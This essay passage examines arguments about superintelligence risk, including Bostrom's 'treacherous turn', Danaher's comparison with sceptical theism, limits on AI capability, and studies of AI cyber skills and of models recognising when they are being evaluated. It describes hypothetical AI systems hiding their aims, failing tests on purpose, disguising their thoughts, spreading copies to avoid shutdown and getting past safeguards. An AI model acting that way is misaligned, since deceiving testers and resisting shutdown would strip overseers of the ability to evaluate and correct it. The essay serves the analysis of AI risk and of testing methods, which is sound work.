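Line 2 can't be true of two systems with opposite goals. If one's goal is to kill everyone and the other's is to keep everyone alive, at least one will fail. Bostrom's own argument avoids this problem by claiming that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over all rivals. That claim is about timing and relative strength, so evidence about how quickly competing developers catch up would bear on it.

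Defenders can also give a reason to expect harm rather than help. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports the common argument that power, resources and survival would help an AI achieve almost any goal. If so, systems with many different goals might take resources that people need. This is a better reason to favour one outcome than any that defenders of the basilisk could offer. But the argument assumes that the system has limits. A system that could do anything wouldn't need more resources or protection against being switched off. So the argument supports a worry about powerful but limited systems, and adding line 2 would undermine it.

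### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

An argument can also give an AI unlimited ability by assuming that it can deceive perfectly. Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compares one of Bostrom's arguments with a debate about God.

The problem of evil is the argument that suffering is evidence against a perfectly good and all-powerful God. In William Rowe's example, a deer suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering doesn't seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't necessary, and such a God wouldn't have allowed unnecessary suffering. Sceptical theists reject the step from "doesn't seem necessary" to "probably isn't". They say people know too little about what is good, and what those goods depend on, to judge whether God has a reason to allow the suffering.

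Critics of Bostrom proposed testing an AI in a closed, simulated environment and releasing it only after it had behaved well many times. Bostrom replied that an AI with hostile aims would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. He calls the moment when its behaviour changes the treacherous turn. Danaher points out that this reply has the same structure as sceptical theism. Bostrom rejects the step from "seems harmless" to "probably is harmless" because the AI can plan further ahead than its testers.

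Sceptical theism may cast doubt on more than its defenders intend. Suppose you find a child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding. You should obviously help. But if terrible suffering may serve a good that no human can understand, then for all you know, helping the child would prevent that good. Critics say a consistent sceptical theist would have no idea what to do.

Danaher argues that the treacherous turn spreads doubt in a similar way, though only about AI. Bostrom says that a hostile system might fail difficult tests to hide its abilities, and might disguise its thoughts if programmers inspected its workings. If so, a system's performance and behaviour don't show that it is weak or safe. Danaher asks whether IBM's Watson, a computer that won a television quiz show, might already be dangerous and waiting to act. Bostrom also suggests that an AI might let people destroy it because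 it expects them to build another with similar goals, so even destroying a system wouldn't show that the danger had passed.

Danaher thinks this leads to one of two conclusions. We could decide that the doubts are absurd. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises don't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, and everyone sensibly ignores this in daily life. Perhaps we should treat the treacherous turn the same way and keep relying on careful tests. Or we could take the doubts seriously, stop all AI research now and hope that no system is already deceiving us. Pointing to the benefits of AI wouldn't help, because a hostile system could provide benefits for years as part of its plan.

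He doesn't choose between these conclusions. He says that people who debate AI risk need to agree on how plausible a scenario must be before it counts, since a mere possibility can now carry great weight. He thinks doubt is more reasonable about an AI than about God in one respect, because people see an AI's behaviour only in a few artificial settings, whereas if God made the world, everything in it is evidence of God's intentions.

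The second conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the same reasoning applies to bad behaviour. A benevolent system might misbehave in tests to frighten its makers into being more careful. If a perfect strategist could have a hidden reason for anything it does, threats and sabotage aren't evidence of hostile aims either. Anyone who treats them as warnings must accept that behaviour is some evidence of aims.

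### How much a test can show

Bostrom's defenders don't need to claim that an AI could hide its aims perfectly. An invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that half of all systems of a certain kind have good aims and pass every test. The other half have bad aims. One in ten of the systems with bad aims hides them perfectly, and the rest have an independent 10 per cent chance of giving themselves away in each test. After a system passes n tests, the probability that it has bad aims is

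$$\frac{0.05+0.45\times0.9^n}{0.55+0.45\times0.9^n}$$

| Tests passed | Probability of bad aims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | about 17% |
| 100 | about 9% |
| 1,000 | about 9% |

Testing can greatly reduce the probability that a system has bad aims, but not below about 9 per cent, because perfect hiders pass every test. An agent that obeys the dogmatic prior likewise never sees evidence against it. If every system with bad aims were a perfect hider, the probability would stay at 50 per cent however many tests the system passed. The result therefore depends on how common perfect hiders are, and people can look for evidence about that. Engineers could deliberately build systems with hidden aims and count how many the tests catch. A sceptical theist has no comparable way to find out how often God has hidden reasons.

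This answers much of Danaher's worry. Nothing in Watson's design suggests that it could plan a long deception, and this evidence doesn't depend on how Watson behaves in a test. Strategic deception is also an ordinary idea, unlike a good that no human can understand. People often behave better during inspections, but nobody concludes that inspections are worthless.

Perfect concealment is also in tension with the rest of Bostrom's story. The system hides because it isn't yet strong enough to defeat people openly, but it must already be able to deceive them in every test they can devise. Both could be true, since lying can be easier than fighting. But then the argument depends on how good the system is at each, and calling it superintelligent doesn't specify that.

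### Limits on what intelligence can do

*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and three universities, says that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and lists several kinds of limit.

- Physics limits how fast signals can travel, how much energy computation needs and how much information fits into a given space.
- Some experiments take as long as they take. If a drug trial has to follow patients for five years, a better designer can't finish it in one, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace the patients.
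- Building things takes time, energy and materials.
- Measurements have finite precision, and nobody has complete information.
- Some problems require an impractical amount of computation, and no program can solve others at all.

Choosing the best combination from 300 items means choosing among 2³⁰⁰ possibilities, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No computer could check them all. But a good method may find an excellent combination after checking only a tiny fraction of them, and for many purposes that is enough. *From AGI to ASI* accepts that we can rarely determine from the limits it describes whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing.

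Lack of information can limit an AI more than lack of computing power. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in the real world because reliable information is limited. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow over time. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately keeps the forecast useful for only about 20 more days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

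Some models of AI progress do produce a literal infinity. If better AI speeds up AI research, ability might grow faster the higher it already is. Let A be a system's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at a rate of A². Then

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=A^2,\qquad A(t)=\frac{1}{1-t}$$

Ability is 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and it has no finite value at time 1. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists limits that would stop real growth from following such a curve all the way, including those of computer chips, learning methods and training data. The infinity shows that the equation stops applying at some point before time 1, but not how capable a system would be by then. A system that levelled off at 100 could still be extremely dangerous.

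#### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "intelligence" obscures a further distinction. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), their 2025 essay separates capability, which is what a system can do in principle, from power, which is how far it can change the world around it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Kapoor says that even capable systems need people and institutions to make certain choices before they have real power.

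In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving itself. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. A brilliant new design wouldn't change this unless the responsible institutions adopted it.

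This is a strong reply to people who expect AI to transform the economy overnight. It is a weaker reason to think people are safe, because institutions can give a system a lot of power very quickly. A company that lets an AI run its computer network has made the choice Kapoor describes, but a system that broke into the network wouldn't need anyone's permission.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan also argues that most tasks aren't like chess, where people fall behind because they can't calculate enough. The task itself limits performance in writing, and what is known limits it in medical research, so more computing power won't always put a machine far ahead of people.

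On this basis, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander objected that human evolution didn't select for forecasting, so there is no reason to think people are close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human intelligence is special because people have mastered their tools, including AI, and not because of biology. They think trained forecasters with simple tools already come close to the smallest error that the available data allow.

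*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on Less Wrong, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The reason for its popularity isn't evidence against its predictions, but AI systems that clearly beat trained people at both forecasting and persuasion would refute them. Even then, a system could forecast elections better than any expert without being able to foresee a result that depends on a chance event next week, and could persuade more people than any professional without being able to persuade everyone of anything. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about both tasks without having to accept line 2. They also admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

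### How much ability the risk argument needs

A superintelligence could have limits and still be beyond human control. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and planning, wherever there is room to do better. This definition allows for limits. Their argument requires only that the system would win a conflict with humanity. They compare it to a strong chess program, because nobody can predict the program's moves, but people can safely predict that it will beat a human opponent.

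*From AGI to ASI* uses "superintelligence" for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and does so perhaps ten times faster. Such a system would be subject to every limit in the list above, but people would still have good reason to fear it if it wanted to harm them.

A limit on what a system can do doesn't always protect people, either. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that AI is unlikely to break mathematical limits, such as those on storing and hiding information, and that a very capable system would be more likely to find a way around the assumptions behind a safeguard. For example, even unbreakable encryption protects data only if nobody gives away the password.

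Yudkowsky and Soares are right that the risk argument doesn't need omnipotence. But without omnipotence, they have to show that the system would be good enough at particular things to beat particular opponents. Chess makes this look easier than it is, because the two sides start with equal forces and the rules never change. In a conflict with an AI, people would start out in control of the power stations, the factories and the armies, and they might have other AI systems to help them. The AI would have advantages too, such as the ability to make exact copies of itself and share what each copy learns. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls it a fallacy to think that people could just pull the plug. Their ability to do so would depend on where the copies were running and how soon anyone noticed a problem.

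The difference between great and unlimited ability matters most when people are deciding whether to add safeguards. In an invented example, a system must get past every safeguard to do harm, and its chance of getting past each one doesn't depend on whether it gets past the others.

| Chance of getting past each safeguard | One safeguard | Four safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | about 6% |
| 90% | 90% | about 66% |
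| 100% (it can overcome any obstacle) | 100% | 100% |

Each further safeguard reduces the risk from a limited system, though the risk may still be far too high. No safeguard works against a system that can overcome any obstacle. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently is generous, because a single weakness might let the system past all four. But such a weakness is a specific problem that engineers can look for and may be able to fix. Expert estimates of extinction risk can't be used to determine which row is right, because a single percentage doesn't specify what abilities the expert assumed the system would have.

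### Measuring abilities instead of assuming them

A bounded argument for AI risk is about a particular ability, how much of it a system has, and how that much could lead to harm. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends a similar approach, in which policy depends on abilities such as expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research, not on whether a system has passed some unspecified threshold for general intelligence. A system that lacks some ordinary human abilities, such as folding clothes, might still endanger national security.

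#### Cyber attacks

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that AI models' cyber skills were improving rapidly. Leading models could complete apprentice-level tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth of the time in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks normally requiring more than ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would take, was doubling about every eight months.

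These results support taking AI-assisted cyber attacks seriously, but they don't show that a model could break into any system. A test has a set goal and a solution that the testers know exists, while a real target may have people defending it. The trend also supports only a specific, limited forecast. If it continued, models would go from handling one-hour tasks to handling eight-hour tasks in two years. Later tests would show whether that forecast was too low or too high.

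*From AGI to ASI* also mentions that in 2026 OpenAI's systems found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. These flaws let someone who already has some access to a computer gain more control over it. The result is strong evidence that AI can find many such flaws, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI's systems could have gained the initial access themselves, or that they wanted to.

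The same skill also helps defenders, since the systems drafted repairs. As with the rival systems in the first table, two sides oppose each other, but here they needn't cancel out and neither has to win completely. The result depends on how quickly attackers can use a flaw and how quickly the owners of the computers install the repair. People can measure both, and a government could pay for faster repairs to reduce the danger.

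#### Recognising a test

The treacherous turn also requires particular skills, and researchers have begun to measure one of them, the ability to recognise a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed AI models 1,000 prompts and records of conversations and tasks, some from tests and others from ordinary use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. For a random pair of one test and one ordinary case, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would give the test the higher rating about 83 per cent of the time. The human comparison group scored 92 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

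This supports part of Bostrom's reply to his critics. A system that can often recognise a test could behave differently in one, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence. The study doesn't show that the models had hidden aims or would use this skill to deceive anyone. In 2025 they were also far from the perfect recognition that would make tests worthless. A hostile system with the same error rate would sometimes mistake a test for real use and reveal itself.

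The score may rise in later models, and testers can respond by making tests more realistic. They can also check whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is watching.

#### What measurements can miss

A test result is usually a lower bound on what a system can do. The testers may have given it poor tools or too little time, and somebody else may later get much more out of the same system. Danaher also worries that a system that recognises a test of a dangerous skill could fail it on purpose. Testers can allow for this by training the system specifically to do well on the task, or by comparing its score with those of similar systems. If a model does well on every related task but badly on the one that would alarm its makers, they have reason to investigate.

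Tests cover only existing systems, while the argument that AI could cause human extinction is usually about later ones. Waiting for a clear measurement could mean waiting too long, especially if AI begins to improve itself quickly, so a developer can reasonably prepare for abilities that no system has yet shown. The right preparations depend on how much improvement the developer expects. A developer who expects next year's model to be ten times better at finding security flaws can hire more people to fix them and restrict who may use the model, but one who expects a model that can do anything has no reason to prefer those precautions to any others.
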